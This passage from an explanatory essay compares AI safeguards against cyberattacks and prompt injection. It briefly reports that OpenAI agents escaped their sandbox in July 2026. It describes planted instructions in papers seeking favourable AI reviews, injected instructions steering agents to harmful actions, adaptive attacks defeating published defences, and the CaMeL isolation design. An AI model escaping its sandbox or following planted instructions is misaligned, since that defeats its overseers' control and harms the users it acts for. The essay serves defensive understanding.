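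These answers predict that refusal would be a poor solution, and in 2026 the leading companies moved towards vetted access, giving a capability only to people they have checked. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to its system card, this was the first release that the company treated, as a precaution, as "High" risk in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities. The framework's 2025 version reserves that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

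OpenAI released Astra anyway, with different levels of access. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access with looser restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

Vetting users is a much better safeguard against cyberattacks than against fraudulent letters, because relatively few people look for flaws in browsers or hospital software. A company can also check more useful facts than an applicant's name, such as whether the applicant maintains the program in question. Vetting doesn't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account, so the company still has to monitor approved users.

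### The effect on defenders and attackers

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Rescorla, Mozilla reported that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic says Mythos also found previously unknown flaws in every major browser. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and they don't show how many of the flaws attackers would have found or used.

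A head start prevents harm only if repairs reach people in time. Suppose a browser has 100 flaws that a model could find, and that attackers would eventually use them all. The maintainers get the model first and repair 80. If every user installs the repairs, attackers can use only 20 flaws, and T is 0.8. But if 30% of users never update, the 80 repaired flaws still work against them. The remaining harm is 0.3 × 80 + 20 = 44, instead of 100, so T falls to 0.56. This assumes that every flaw does equal damage and that users who don't update are no more attractive to attackers than other users.

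Much less is known about the effect on attackers. Rescorla cites work showing similar abilities in open-weight models, which nobody can reserve for approved users. In July he judged that the overall situation favoured attackers and might continue to for some time. He also notes that software maintainers are receiving duplicate reports of the same flaws from researchers who use language models. This suggests that when one person finds a flaw with a model, another person often could too, and may not report it. Public figures don't show how many attacks vetted access has prevented, so it isn't possible to calculate T.

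Whether defenders will eventually win is also disputed. Rescorla discusses an argument from Mozilla that the number of flaws is finite, so AI tools could in time find and remove them. He accepts that this may happen, but expects attackers to be faster in the short term because they have similar tools and repairs take time to deploy. The two views are compatible, and the important disagreement is over how long attackers will keep their advantage. They may keep it indefinitely if programmers add new flaws faster than anyone removes old ones.

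Rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust could reduce the need to search for flaws one at a time. Many vulnerabilities occur because programs written in languages such as C can read or overwrite parts of memory they shouldn't access, and memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Rewriting a large program used to be too expensive in most cases, but developers used Anthropic's Fable model to move a program called Bun into Rust in less than two weeks. Rescorla cautions that Bun wasn't written in C, that engineers struggle to review so much new code, and that nobody yet knows how secure such rewrites will be.

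Unlike a filter, this kind of defence works whoever the attacker is and whichever model they use. The five questions miss this advantage because they are about restricting the model's ability, and the same ability can also be used to remove what an attacker would have used.

Who gets access first also matters. Rescorla wants governments to prioritize critical systems such as hospitals and water supplies, and widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. Many of these open-source projects have very little money and can't spare people for security work. If vetted access goes mainly to large companies, it could protect Firefox well but leave a small project vulnerable even though thousands of other programs depend on it.

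### Prompt injection

Prompt injection has both a human and an AI cause. Somebody plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them. This was reportedly attempted in the petition to the Brazilian labour court. The victim is usually the user, who wants the safeguard to work as much as the developer does.

People have already tried prompt injection outside the laboratory. Rescorla cites a researcher who found hidden instructions in 18 scientific papers in 2025, asking any AI reviewer for a favourable review. It is unclear whether the instructions worked. Security researchers have also shown that planted instructions can make agents take harmful actions in Google Workspace and in AI-run browsers.

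The weakness comes from how language models receive their input. A user may give an instruction and a document separately, but the software joins them into a single stream of text. It puts markers between the parts, but Rescorla says these aren't enough to prevent confusion.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and some databases carried them out. Engineers largely solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats data as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts each token from all the text before it, including any markers meant to separate instructions from data. Training can make a model more likely to follow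 the user than instructions in a document, but the software doesn't enforce this. The NCSC warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advised them to limit the damage it can do.

Detection has a poor record against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, tailoring the attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

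### CaMeL

The alternative is to assume that a planted instruction will sometimes fool the model, and to ensure that it still can't cause a forbidden action. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from her plumber.

1. One model reads only her request and turns it into a short program, which finds the plumber's latest email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. This model never sees the email.
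2. A second model reads the email and extracts those two details. It has no tools, so it can't send a message or move money.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each action, the software checks this record against a set of policies. One policy might allow payments only to accounts that the user has saved, and ask her about any others.

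An instruction hidden in the email can't add a new step, such as forwarding her other messages to a stranger, because the program was complete before anything read the email. It might still make the second model extract the wrong account number, so the payment policy is necessary.

CaMeL doesn't have to recognise a planted instruction, so rewording the instruction doesn't help an attacker. As with an action monitor, the guarantee holds only if the policies are right and the software that enforces them has no faults. The user can also undo it by approving a payment without reading the warning, which is more likely if the system asks her twenty times a day.

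Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, while an unprotected system completed 84%, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in twelve. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

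That loss of performance seems acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account, but it can be much larger for other kinds of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, which could let planted text change its plan. In the paper's system, a model plans all the possible branches in advance. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the best models. An attacker couldn't add instructions but could still influence which branch the agent followed, so this design needs further safeguards.

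Some tasks don't fit the approach. If a user tells an agent to do whatever her manager's email asks, nobody can write the program without reading the email. Limits on actions also can't protect the content of an answer. If a user asks an agent to rate a paper that contains a planted request for a high mark, the agent can follow that request without breaking any rule about permissions, because the user asked for a rating. Rescorla therefore calls such defences at best a partial solution.

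He nevertheless recommends designing agents as if the model were as malicious as possible, and limiting what it can do accordingly. Another advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know why a model might misbehave. The bank account is equally safe from a planted instruction, an honest mistake and a misaligned model, as long as the software enforces the limits. That enforcement can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026.

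Prompt injection is about as hard to prevent as fraudulent letters on the first three questions, because nobody can define a planted instruction exactly enough for a filter, models can't reliably detect one, and attackers adapt. Where the harm can be stopped turned out to matter more, since a developer can block a payment without recognising the text that caused it. Misleading ratings and summaries involve no separate action to block, and they proved as hard to prevent as the first three questions predicted.

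| | Intimate images | Cyberattacks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone define it exactly? | Mostly, with disputes about revealing clothing | A break-in, yes; dangerous help, no | Forbidden actions, yes; planted text, no |
| Can the system see it? | It can detect nudity but not consent | It can find the flaw but not the user's purpose | Not reliably |
| Does anyone adapt? | Yes, by rewording or changing tools | Yes, including with open-weight models | Yes, by rewording |
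| Is there a place to stop it? | Hosted models, app stores and web services | The flawed software, if repairs come first | The agent's permissions and data flows |
| Does one output or action cause it? | Yes | Usually a series of actions | Often one action, sometimes one answer |
| Result so far | Three of four chatbots refused in tests; nudifier sites continue | Many flaws found; effect on attackers unknown | Strong protection for actions, little for answers |
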